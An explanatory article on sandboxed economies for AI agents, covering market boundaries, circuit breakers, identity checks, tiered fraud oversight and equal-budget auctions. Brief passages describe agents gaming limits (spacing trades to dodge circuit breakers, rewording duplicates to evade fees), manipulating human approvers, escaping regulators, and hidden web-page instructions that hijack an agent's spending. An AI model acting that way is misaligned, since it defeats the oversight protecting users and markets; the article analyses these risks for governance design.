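# Sandboxed economies and steerable markets for AI agents

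## What a sandboxed agent economy is

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying a product or negotiating a price, with little step-by-step human direction. Its user is the person or organisation it acts for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes the example of an agent that might one day be told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to find suppliers, set prices and pay bills, and some of the suppliers and customers may have agents of their own. An agent economy is the set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another.

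A market rule determines who may trade, how the parties set a price, what each pays, or what happens when one breaks a promise. Some are laws and others are code on a platform. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) discusses a new one from Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites. Its "pay-per-crawl" feature lets a site's owner charge AI agents for reading the site, so that the agents causing the extra traffic help to pay for it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome.

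*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025) applies this way of thinking to agent economies as a whole. The paper, by seven researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that agents will soon trade too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise each deal, so the rules have to be in place beforehand. It sketches auctions in which every user starts with the same budget, "mission economies" that pay agents for progress on a public goal, a special currency for agents, and several tiers of automated and human oversight. It calls this setting a sandbox economy, meaning an agent economy seen as a space with a boundary between it and the human economy. *Summary of a new DeepMind paper*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the design of such markets perhaps the most important mechanism design problem of the day. The proposal is a framework,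 and the researchers recommend pilot programmes because they think theory alone will not settle whether it works.

### Two agents and one room

One of the paper's examples is a holiday booking. Agents A and B act for different people and try to book the same room for the same date through a third agent, C. One traveller wants to be close to the beach and may need a gym, while the other wants good public transport. On an ordinary booking site, the faster customer gets the room and the slower one has to start again. But A and B also know their users' other preferences and pending requests, so they can bargain based on how much the room matters to each user. A gives up the room, and B pays A in agent currency, which exists only for trade among agents. A later spends it on a request its user cares about more.

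Suppose the room is worth 40 units of agent currency to A's user and 70 to B's, beyond the hotel bill. If B pays A 55 units for it, A's user receives 15 units more than the room was worth to them, and B's user gets the room for 15 units less than it is worth to them. Any payment between 40 and 70 leaves both users better off, though the amount changes how much each gains.

This depends on A knowing what the room is worth to its user compared with things the user has not yet obtained. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons an agent may not know this. People cannot fully state what they want, and agents misread what people do state. They expect these problems to be worse when many features matter at once. Someone selling a house mostly weighs price against speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, and booking a holiday seems more like buying a house. The example also leaves aside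 a problem with the payment. If agents earn money by letting another agent have a room, an agent can profit from requesting rooms its user never wanted, so the market would need a rule that makes false requests unprofitable.

### Origin and boundary

Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy is spontaneous if it arises from many separate deployments, and intentional if somebody designs and builds it. Permeability is how much events in either the sandbox economy or the human economy affect the other. An impermeable economy has a sealed boundary.

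| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Spontaneous** | Agents that shop for their users on ordinary retail sites | Agents that trade only with each other because people find it impractical to deal with them (hypothetical) |
| **Intentional** | A supervised pilot market that manages a university campus's electricity (proposed) | A simulated market that shares out cold air among 100 offices |

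Shahidi and colleagues cite existing shopping agents that search for products, buy them and negotiate, though imperfectly. Nobody had to design a special market for them first. A campus electricity market, one of the pilots that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would be designed from the start, but real power would cross its boundary, so a failure could leave buildings short of electricity.

The office market is a simulation from *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011), in which 100 offices draw cold air from a shared pipe. Each office's agent reports how much cooling it would buy at each possible price, and an auctioneer program looks for the price at which demand matches supply. The market performed as well as a central controller with data on the whole building, although each agent used only local data. The result depended on the market's design, since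 an earlier market for the same problem, by Huberman and Clearwater, did much worse than the central controller. The simulation is a good case for intentional markets, but its money and cold air existed only inside a program, so nothing could leak, and the researchers wrote every agent. Agents with rival owners may have reasons to misreport what they want.

The remaining cell, for economies that are both spontaneous and impermeable, is close to empty. Tomašev and colleagues give no actual example, and suggest only that practical difficulties in dealings between humans and AIs might produce some separation without anyone planning it. Even a shop that served only agents would probably sell things that their users wanted, so its prices and failures would matter to people outside.

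Real designs will therefore mostly sit between the extremes, and the original paper acknowledges that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible route for harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a December follow-up by an overlapping group, calls this the leakage problem.

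### Why the default is an open market

*Virtual Agent Economies* assumes that, unless something changes, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident and will probably be permeable. If it were fully permeable, Tomašev and colleagues write, AI agents would simply be taking part in the existing human economy. They still call this a "sandbox", even though nothing separates it from the human economy, because the term lets them compare the default with the designed and insulated alternatives.

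The paper's explanation for the default is that permeability is a collective property. If one shop turns away AI agents, its competitors gain the business and the agent economy remains almost as permeable as before. Each shop therefore has a reason to stay open to agents even if all of them would prefer a barrier, which makes insulation a collective action problem. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of permeability as the "critical and controllable design variable". A government or a coalition large enough to bind most participants might control it, but an individual developer could not.

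The assumption rests on the rapid spread of agents and on new technical standards that let agents exchange messages with one another and use outside tools. The incentives that Shahidi and colleagues describe also support it. Someone who uses an agent to shop for a gas grill wants a grill at a good price, and an agent shut off from the human economy cannot get them one.

The same work notes, however, that platforms may restrict outside agents and require customers to use the platform's own. It calls these "bowling-shoe" agents because the platform supplies them, as a bowling alley supplies shoes. Such an agent may favour its platform's products. If enough platforms did this, the spontaneous economy would have internal barriers after all, but separate companies would put them up for commercial reasons, in places that might do nothing to stop a crisis from spreading. The default therefore looks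 plausible as a broad direction, but how open the economy would be remains uncertain.

### Three meanings of "sandbox"

Software engineers use "sandbox" to mean an environment that restricts a program's access to the rest of the machine or network. Regulators use it to mean a supervised trial in which firms test a product at limited scale. A sandbox economy is a set of markets with a boundary around them, though the boundary may be leaky.

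The agent-economy proposals combine all these kinds of sandbox. In the December paper, Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to run in its own software sandbox inside the larger sandbox of the market, and to reach the market only after passing local safety checks. The September paper recommends regulatory sandboxes to test small agent economies, such as one that manages a city's autonomous delivery vehicles or allocates water in a farming district. Success with one kind of sandbox is little evidence of success with another. For example, an agent that never escapes its software environment can still help cause a price collapse through trades that the market allows, and a regulator's trial can run smoothly for months because it is small.

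### Earlier markets inside computers

Ygge and Akkermans trace the idea of running machines by market to 1968, when Sutherland proposed an auction for time on a PDP-1 computer, with more money for users whose projects mattered more. In Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), a networked processor with a task announces it, other processors that can do the task send bids, and the first processor awards the contract. In his example, a sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, the bids list a processor's position and sensors but contain no prices. Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) added money. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, programs pay for storage and processor time and pass the cost on to whomever they serve. If one user owns the machine and all the programs, the currency circulates inside. But Miller and Drexler also wanted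 these markets to join up with human ones, so that programmers could earn royalties and customers could shape the software by what they bought. They saw this openness as an advantage, while the DeepMind paper describes it as a benefit that carries a risk of contagion. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, built a market for idle time on networked workstations, and Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, found that a carefully constructed artificial economy could allocate resources efficiently. A workshop report from later in the 1990s, *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, noted that ordinary currency automatically connects events inside an agent system to events outside, which makes the system permeable.

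Economists writing in 2025 took up a harder case, in which agents serve different users and spend real money. Shahidi and colleagues start from transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help to explain how firms organise themselves, and AI agents may greatly reduce all of them. They expect agents first to help with single tasks, then to take over routine steps, and eventually to prompt firms to redesign whole processes around them. This ease can also cause problems. When applicants can send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers have more to read and less information to judge candidates by. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to prices when agents choose for people and sometimes choose wrongly. If each buyer is small and the mistakes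 are independent and average out, prices can still reflect what people want. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh add that agents still lack institutions that human markets rely on, including registered identities, clear liability and records of past conduct, so a spontaneous agent economy would start without them.

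### What would count as steering and containment

Steering means changing a market's rules or payments to move its outcomes in an intended direction. The December paper by Tomašev and colleagues contains a small example. When many agents search a shared database, one that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive, at no cost to itself. Under the proposal, a program would compare each new entry with verified existing ones and charge a high fee if the entry is 95% redundant and a low fee if it is new and verifiable. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm they impose on others. Tomašev and colleagues concede that duplication is sometimes useful, so the fee would need a measure of information value that suits the problem.

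Running the market with and without the fee and comparing the quality of the searches would test whether the fee steers the market. A fall in measured duplication would be weaker evidence, because agents might learn to reword old material until it scored as new. The same test applies to more ambitious schemes. Someone has to name the intended outcome in advance, and that outcome has to improve relative to a market under the old rules, preferably for long enough for agents to adapt. Getting agents to follow the rules is easier than improving the outcome. Miller and Drexler pointed out that a computer system can make some rules impossible to break, whereas a legal system can only punish violations, but agents may follow an unbreakable rule perfectly and still produce a bad result.

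Containment means preventing failures in an agent economy from spreading outside it. One tool for this is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when a set limit is crossed. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiered version. The system might respond to a local problem by raising transaction costs or slowing down particular agents, and to a severe one by pausing all non-essential activity across the market until overseers identify the cause.

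Containment can only be judged after a failure, because months of calm trading don't test the barrier. An assessment should compare the damage that a crash or fraud inside the market does to people outside with the damage the same event would have done without the barrier. It should also measure how much worthwhile trade still gets through, since anyone can contain a market by switching it off. Good containment doesn't show that a market is steered well, because a well-insulated market can still allocate its resources badly. A market can also meet its designers' goals and still pass a crash on to people who have never used an agent.

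## How the boundary with the human economy would be controlled

The boundary around a sandbox economy is mainly meant to contain financial contagion, in which a crash among agents sets off a crash in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues compare agent markets with high-frequency trading, in which fairly simple algorithms trade shares faster than people can react. Such trading probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, and they expect something similar once personal assistants haggle for their users at machine speed. They also want to contain fraud. If one agent cheats another in a sealed market, nobody outside is harmed, but in a permeable market the victim's user loses real money. Some fraud is particular to agents. For example, an attacker can hide instructions on a web page that make an agent spend its user's money or give away private data when it reads them.

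Their list also includes the displacement of human workers, which they call perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox. The controls at the boundary deal with crashes and fraud, which are failures, but a job loss usually isn't one. A law firm that hands its paralegal work to agents is using the agent economy as its designers intended, so a monitor would have no reason to flag the payment. A boundary could protect the paralegals only by blocking useful work. Tomašev and colleagues seem to accept this, since their remedies for displacement are retraining, portable benefits and negative income taxes, all of which operate outside the market.

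### A currency with a narrow exit

In the hotel example, agent B paid agent A in agent currency. If prices among agents collapse the next day, that currency loses value first, and A's user has the same bank balance as before. Tomašev and colleagues hope a separate currency would provide this kind of insulation, but it can only be partial because the hotel has to be paid in dollars. They therefore allow some exchange, for example so that a company can buy its agents a computing budget. They suggest that people supervise the exchange, but don't propose a specific limit. Their nearest model is the community currency, a local money that a town or charity might issue to encourage local trade. They discuss options for it ranging from banning exchange to setting a low ceiling on it. They would also consider several specialised currencies, so that the collapse of one does not spread to agents that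 use another.

A ceiling on withdrawals limits how much money can leave the market. If a market has a million users and each can withdraw at most $200 a day, no more than $200 million can leave in a day, whatever the agents do. But a user who bought agent currency before a crash will still lose money, and a shop that relies on agents to restock its shelves will run short if they stop trading, even if no currency crosses the boundary. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, how well a sandbox insulates the human economy depends on the share of economic activity that goes through it. A ceiling can also encourage holders who suspect trouble to withdraw early. If the limit is too low, they may sell their currency unofficially, as users of other supposedly closed currencies have done.

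### One suspicious sale

Suppose a swindler advertises a holiday flat that doesn't exist. The swindler's agent, S, asks 900 units of agent currency for a week's stay, and a traveller's agent, T, is ready to pay.

S needs an identity before it can trade. The September paper proposes decentralised identifiers, unique IDs that each lead to a file of cryptographic keys. S signs its offers with a private key and anyone can check the signature, so S cannot pose as the agent of a well-known hotel chain. But the ID alone doesn't reveal who the swindler is, and the simplest version, for disposable agents, requires no registration. In December, Tomašev and colleagues went further and proposed a market that would admit an agent only after tying its ID to its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would apply to any agents that this agent helps to create. This would keep out anonymous swindlers,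 but perhaps not those who use stolen identity documents.

T then asks for verifiable credentials, which are statements that an issuer has signed, such as a marketplace's confirmation that S has completed 50 sales. T can detect a forged credential, but still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. The swindler can also earn genuine credentials by setting up forty seller accounts that buy cheap items from one another, which can soon give S a spotless record.

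Proof of personhood is a defence against those forty accounts, because it checks that each one belongs to a different person. Tomašev and colleagues mention BrightID, in which verified people vouch for others they know, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris. They would demand such proof mainly where the market gives something away, such as a starting budget, since one party with many false identities could otherwise collect it repeatedly and distort any auction that followed. If the market also demanded proof from sellers, the swindler would be limited to one account, or would have to pay thirty-nine people to lend their names. The check does not show whether an account's owner is honest.

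When T pays, the market records the sale in a ledger. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone later alters an entry, the fingerprints stop matching. This protects the record from undetected changes but doesn't check whether it is true, so a false description of a flat stays in the ledger.

The ledger also conflicts with the design's privacy protections. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to protect users with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. T could prove that it has 900 units without disclosing its whole budget, so S could not raise the price to match. But the proofs are also meant to make it hard for observers to link an agent's dealings over time, and those links would expose the forty accounts. Somebody would have to decide which overseers may see the links.

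Oversight has three tiers. In the first, automated monitors watch trades as they happen, and one detects that forty accounts have been buying from each other in circles. It flags the sale to the second tier, an automated adjudicator, which places a temporary hold on the 900 units and collects the relevant records. If the swindler has already asked to change the money into dollars, a slow or limited exchange gives the hold time to take effect. The third tier is a human expert, who can phone the building's owner, learn that there is no flat, and return the money. Regulators could then revoke S's credentials.

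In practice a fraud of this size might never reach the expert, because Tomašev and colleagues reserve human review for the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. To see why they have to, suppose a market has 10 million sales a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its monitors catch 95% of the frauds and wrongly flag one honest sale in a thousand. They would flag 950 frauds and about 10,000 honest sales a day, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would occupy more than 200 people full time. An automated adjudicator would therefore settle most cases, and more than nine in ten of the sales that reached it would be honest. The supervised pilots that the paper recommends would be a good place to measure these error rates, since the argument for automatic holds depends heavily on them.

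If nobody can recover the money, someone has to bear the loss. The fault might lie in T's model, its instructions or the safeguards that missed the fraud, and if several agents acted together, it may be impossible to tell how much each was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law treat such a group as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. The law article *How to Count AIs* develops a related idea, the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AIs run. An A-corp can hold property and go to court in its own name.

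### From one wall to four layers

*Distributional AGI Safety*, the December paper, keeps most of these controls but directs them at a larger danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is that capable alone. In their example, one agent gathers company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses the trends, and together they produce a financial report that none could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so the boundary has to contain dangerous capabilities as well as financial losses.

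Their answer is to combine four layers of defence:

- **Market design.** Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks payments, messages and running code before they affect outside systems. Firewalls divide the market into sub-markets, so that an agent that runs code cannot directly call one that has access to data.
- **Baseline agent safety.** Each agent has to meet entry standards. It must resist attacks, for example, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to.
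- **Monitoring and oversight.** Overseers map which agents work together, so that they can spot a group whose joint abilities are growing quickly.
- **Regulation.** Courts, insurers and international standards act on the market from outside.

Agents might also have to post a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found them malicious or negligent. If the market catches a fraud with probability *p*, the swindler gains 900 units with probability 1 − *p* and loses the bond with probability *p*, so the fraud stops paying once the bond exceeds 900(1 − *p*)/*p*. Bonds therefore work well only where detection is already good. If the market catches half of all frauds, the bond must exceed 900 units. If it catches only one in ten, the bond must exceed 8,100, and every honest seller has to lock up the same sum to let a flat for 900.

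Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers' failures must be largely uncorrelated for the layered approach to work. If each of the four layers misses one attack in ten, and they miss for unrelated reasons, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. If they share a blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. The condition is hard to meet because AI systems would do much of the monitoring and judging, and copies of one model could share a blind spot, as Hadfield and Koh feared for buyers.

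Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Human approval may become impractical at high volumes, and a capable system might manipulate the people who give it. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents can undercut careful ones unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed limit, for instance by spacing out their trades to avoid a circuit breaker, so the researchers propose keeping the triggers hidden and changing them. This account is much more exact than the September paper about where the gates would be and what could go wrong at each, but the researchers did not test the gates, alone or together.

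*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) responds to the December paper and puts more weight on incentives. It proposes a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, which actions are penalised, and how the system records and reviews evidence. The aim is to make compliance an agent's best option whatever its own goals are. That requires agents to know the penalties, but a market could still keep its triggers hidden, just as tax authorities publish the offences but not what prompts an audit.

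### A boundary around each job

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that existing systems let one agent plan a job, carry it out and judge the result, and proposes a separation of powers modelled on constitutional government. Agents act as the legislature by negotiating a contract that breaks a job into tasks and sets which programs may work on each, how much they may spend and what the penalties are. Software executes the contract and refuses any request to a program the contract doesn't list. People act as the court. They write a charter that every contract must satisfy, and they can halt the work. Every agent must have a human owner, whom they can penalise if the agent misbehaves.

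Ruan presents this as a solution to the leakage problem. The DeepMind researchers restrict the market as a whole, whereas Ruan restricts each job, so that an agent can reach only what its current contract names. This could be considerably better for the traveller. The contract might list approved letting agencies, so the software would reject S without having to check whether it was honest. Or the contract might hold the 900 units in escrow until the traveller had the keys.

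Still, if the agents write a bad contract that satisfies the charter, the software will carry it out, including any payment it permits into the human economy. Restricting each job separately also does little to prevent contagion, since a thousand valid contracts could all require their agents to sell at the same moment. Ruan tries to address such dangers with more than sixty supervisory institutions, but concedes that the judicial body and the voting rules are still only conceptual, and that the supervisors could come under the influence of the agents they supervise. The paper's main example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a design exercise. Ruan also sets targets for the cost of supervision, from 5% of transaction value within one company to 12% in the widest markets, but has no measurements to show that either is achievable.

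Ruan argues that only a public blockchain would work at internet scale. This claim should be treated with some caution because Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the design uses, although Ruan accepts that a single company could run the same separation of powers on an ordinary database. The principle that whoever plans a job shouldn't also judge the result doesn't depend on a blockchain, and the DeepMind design could adopt it.

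### Who would close the border

All of these designs need someone to put the boundary in place, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that no single actor can. As an example, suppose two shopping platforms, A and B, each choose whether to restrict AI agents or open to them. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B restricts | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

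If B restricts, A gets 4 by opening and 3 by restricting. If B opens, A gets 2 by opening and 1 by restricting. A therefore does better by opening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both open and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restricted.

A penalty can change this. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) gives the general rule that the best joint outcome becomes stable once the sanction exceeds the gain from defecting. Here the gain is 1 whatever the other platform does, so any certain fine above 1 makes restriction the better choice. If regulators detect only a quarter of the platforms that open secretly, the fine has to exceed 4. Two platforms might maintain restriction without a regulator if each threatens to open permanently once the other does. A platform that opens first would then gain 1 now and lose 1 in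 every later round, leaving it worse off if it values each round at more than half as much as the one before. With hundreds of platforms, some new or close to failing, such threats are much less credible.

The payoffs also assume that openness attracts customers. Suppose shoppers distrusted open platforms, so that a platform that opened alone got 2.5 instead of 4. Neither platform would then want to leave a shared barrier. The difficulty would be getting both behind it, and an agreement or a common safety certificate might be enough for that. Whether openness attracts customers probably varies by industry. Tomašev and colleagues expect decisions about permeability to differ between sectors, with sealed testing first in the riskier ones.

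### Getting around the boundary, and running it

An agent may be able to leave the sandbox. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that move between computing providers and countries, and make payments through financial networks that anyone can use without permission. A regulator who licenses companies or polices a territory has little control over such agents. One option is to regulate the people and businesses that deal with them. Tomašev and colleagues raised the possibility of making trade with unregistered agents illegal. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registering agents, and argues that registration can act as a kind of off-switch if businesses have to check it before they trade. Wherever an agent runs, it will probably buy things like hotel rooms, bank transfers or computing time from businesses with physical premises,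 which regulators can reach. Registration would be much less effective against agents that deal only with one another or with people who ignore the law.

Other proposals rely less on prohibition. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would make registration voluntary and reward it. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, standard registration brings legal protections, and full registration requires a bond and an agreed way to settle disputes. The resulting records would help insurers cover agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would require each copy of a self-copying agent to register when it is made, and the system would not relay anything for unregistered copies. Proposals published in the newsletter AI Frontiers, which drew on a workshop in August 2026, combine registration with limits on what agents can do in the financial system, so that a rogue agent cannot easily amass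 money.

Most of this infrastructure is still missing. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm, by contrast, must register with a US state before it can sue in that state's courts. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework calls for every agent to have a verifiable identity and an audit trail, though Ruan describes compliance as voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February. According to a related paper, organisations commonly run agents under generic accounts without giving each agent its own identity.

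Strict rules may also drive trade to places that have none. In December, Tomašev and colleagues called for international coordination to prevent such safe havens. Another possible reply, from their September paper, is that even partial separation can limit contagion. Whether it does depends on where the trade goes. Suppose a crash costs users 10% of the money they have in an open agent market and 2% in an insulated one. If the rules drive 30% of the money into ordinary open markets, users lose 4.4% in total, compared with 10% if there were no boundary. But if that 30% goes to an unpoliced market where a crash costs 40%, users as a group lose 13.4%, which is more than they would have lost without the boundary.

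Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work even on agents that stay in the sandbox, if they make decisions nobody can interpret at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a serious problem for automated adjudicators, which have to judge whether a sale was dishonest. It matters less for a cap on withdrawals or a refusal to relay messages, because neither requires anyone to understand why the agent acted. *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on the same distinction when it proposes limiting what agents do even where their communication stays opaque.

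There is no comparable reply to worries about the power of whoever runs the boundary. The people who keep the register, supervise the exchange and order the holds could use the same tools against a competitor, and a large platform running the boundary would have a reason to favour its own agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture these controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. They ask for several independent overseers and a balance between central and decentralised control, but leave open how to keep the overseers accountable. Ruan's separate branches are a more definite answer, though Ruan also lists capture as an unsolved problem. Solving the collective action problem could make the risk of capture worse, because a fine that keeps every platform behind the barrier requires an authority that can watch and punish all of them.

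## Auctions with equal budgets as a fairness rule

If agents in a market bid with their users' own money, the richest users can outbid everyone else, and controls on what leaves the market don't prevent this. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of agent currency and auctioning shared resources such as computing power, access to private datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of a queue. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who in 1981 used an imaginary auction to work out what an equal share of resources would be.

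### The island auction

Dworkin imagines castaways dividing up a desert island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes an auctioneer who keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning nobody would prefer another person's whole bundle of goods to their own.

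*Dworkin's Auction*, a set of 2018 course notes from Pomona College, compares the equal-budget auction with two simpler ideas of equality. Giving everyone identical bundles would ignore differences in taste. Making everyone equally satisfied would give the most to people with expensive tastes, however little that left for everyone else. In the auction, people choose what they want but pay more for things that others want too, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan could be as large a share as a ranch in Wyoming.

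In the agent version, credits replace clamshells, and each agent's bids should reflect how strongly its user wants each resource. Users would have to authorize the bidding and perhaps approve high bids separately. The market would issue new credits from time to time so the allocation could follow changes in what people want.

### Prices that clear the market

Economists call the formal version competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, in *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, trace it to work by Foley in 1967 and Varian in 1974. Every agent receives the same budget *B* and faces the same list of prices *p*. It picks the bundle *x* that its user values most among those whose total cost, *p*·*x*, is at most *B*. The prices clear the market if the agents' choices together use up exactly what is available.

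The result passes the envy test because every bundle that anyone bought cost at most *B*, so everyone could have bought it. If one user had preferred another's bundle, that user's agent would have bought it instead.

Suppose a market has 10 computing hours and 10 priority slots for two users, A and B, who have 100 credits each. A values an hour at 4 and a slot at 1, while B values them at 2 and 1. B values an hour twice as much as a slot, so B will buy some of each only if an hour costs exactly twice as much. The goods must also cost 200 credits in total, the users' combined budget, so an hour costs 13.33 credits and a slot costs 6.67. A gets more value per credit from hours, so A buys 7.5 of them, and B buys the other 2.5 and all the slots. The table compares this outcome with an equal split and with three variations.

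| Case | Price of an hour, a slot | A gets | B gets | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no market | none | 5 hours, 5 slots | 5 hours, 5 slots | 25 | 15 |
| Equal budgets | 13.33, 6.67 | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours, 10 slots | 30 | 15 |
| A's agent is twice as productive | 13.33, 6.67 | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours, 10 slots | 60 | 15 |
| A has a second account | 20, 10 | 10 hours | 10 slots | 40 | 10 |
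| B overstates the value of hours | 15, 5 | 6.67 hours | 3.33 hours, 10 slots | 26.67 | 16.67 |

With equal budgets, A would get only 20 from B's bundle, and B would get 15 from A's, the same as from B's own, so neither envies the other. The equal split also passes the envy test, since both bundles are identical. But the market outcome is more efficient than the equal split, because A gains 5 and B loses nothing.

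The envy test can also leave prices undecided. In an example from the Pomona College notes, Bob has 4 baskets of eggs, John has 2, and there are 6 bottles of wine to divide. The division passes the test whether Bob gets one bottle and John five, or Bob gets two and John four. The choice matters to both of them, but the theory doesn't determine which division to use. Whoever runs an agent market could therefore favour one group of users by choosing among the divisions that pass.

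### A stronger agent and a second account

Suppose A's agent becomes twice as productive, so that A gets 8 from an hour and 2 from a slot. A still values an hour four times as much as a slot, so A makes the same purchases at the same prices. A's result doubles to 60 and B's stays at 15. The allocation still passes the envy test, because B, using B's own agent, would also get 15 from A's 7.5 hours. B might well envy A's agent, but the test compares only the bundles they bought, which don't include the agents.

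Tomašev and colleagues hope that equal currency will reduce the unfair advantage of having a more capable system. They acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly or make better use of what it buys. In the example, A's agent doesn't bid any differently, so its whole advantage comes from making better use of what it buys, and equal budgets don't reduce that advantage.

Now suppose A's agent is ordinary again, but A registers a second identity and collects another 100 credits. The price of an hour rises to 20 and the price of a slot to 10. A buys all ten hours, which are worth 40 to A, and B gets only the slots, which are worth 10 to B. A's hours would be worth 20 to B, so B envies A. But an operator who runs the envy test account by account won't detect this. Each of A's accounts holds five hours, which B values at 10, the same as B's slots. The test therefore works only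 if the operator knows which accounts belong to the same person, which proof of personhood is meant to establish.

B can also cheat without a second account. If B claims that an hour is worth 3 instead of 2, the prices change to 15 and 5. B still gets all the slots and can now buy 3.33 hours, for a total true value of 16.67. This works because B is half the market. It should work much less well among thousands of users, where one user's claims barely move the prices, than in a small pilot.

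### Insurance against a weak agent

Dworkin recognised that equal budgets of clamshells would not make up for unequal talents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism*, he treats a person's abilities as resources, so someone who needs a wheelchair has a smaller share than someone with the same goods who can walk. To decide how much compensation is due, he imagines an insurance market in which people know how common each disability or lack of talent is, but not whether they have it themselves. The state then taxes everyone as if they had bought the average policy and pays those who turn out to need compensation.

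The agent proposal has no equivalent of this insurance. Its closest provision is the safety net for people who lose their jobs, which would not help someone whose agent is merely worse than other people's.

Suppose you were considering such an insurance policy and had an even chance of being A, who has the doubly productive agent, or B. Without insurance you would get 60 or 15, an average of 37.5. A policy that moved 20 credits from A to B would leave prices unchanged, and you would get 48 or 18, an average of 33. Only a very cautious person would buy it, because it cuts the good outcome by 12 and improves the bad one by only 3, since a credit buys more value for A than for B. A policy that let B use A's kind of agent would be more attractive. It would raise B's result to 30 without taking any hours from A, though someone would have to pay to run the better agent.

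Otsuka thinks that insurance of this kind falls short of equality. If the only affordable policy pays partial compensation, people who buy it and go blind will still envy those who can see. Dworkin answers that equality means facing the same risks, not ending up in the same position. If a miracle cure made full insurance cheap, Otsuka thinks it would bring society closer to equality, while Dworkin thinks equality was already there if everyone had the same chance to insure. Williams defends Dworkin by reading him as judging how institutions respond to misfortune, not how good the outcome is. A cheap and powerful agent would be a bit like the miracle cure. On Otsuka's view, the market's designers would have a reason to get it to everyone, while on Dworkin's they would have to ask whether everyone had a fair opportunity to obtain one.

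Dworkin accepts inequalities that come from people's choices, including gambles they chose to take. A user who could afford a good agent but picked a poor one might therefore have no claim to compensation, unlike a user who could never afford a good one. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, disagrees about gambles, arguing that nobody should be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky.

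Dworkin refused to auction talents themselves, partly because talented people would have to work constantly at their most lucrative job to pay for their own time, which he thought would enslave them. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that this refusal leaves an inequality between the talented and the untalented that egalitarians can't justify. Tomašev and colleagues also leave the agents themselves out of their auction. But Dworkin was worried about enslaving the people who have the talents, and renting out a strong agent doesn't enslave any user. A market could therefore let users spend their equal credits on access to stronger agents, so that the envy test would cover at least part of the capability gap.

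### People without agents, and goods in whole units

The auction only reflects the preferences of people whose agents take part, so someone who has no agent, or doesn't want one, gets nothing from it even if they have credits. This could matter a lot if the priority slots are for something like hospital appointments. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such people would need additional mechanisms, but don't specify any. A public default agent could bid for people who lack one, though it would have to guess what they want. People who object to taking part at all would need some slots kept out of the auction.

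Another difficulty is that many goods come in whole units. If two agents with 100 credits each want a single slot, both can afford it at any price up to 100 and neither can above that, so no price clears the market. Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, avoids this by making budgets slightly unequal. If one agent has 101 credits and the other 100, a price of 100.50 clears the market, and a lottery can decide who gets the extra credit.

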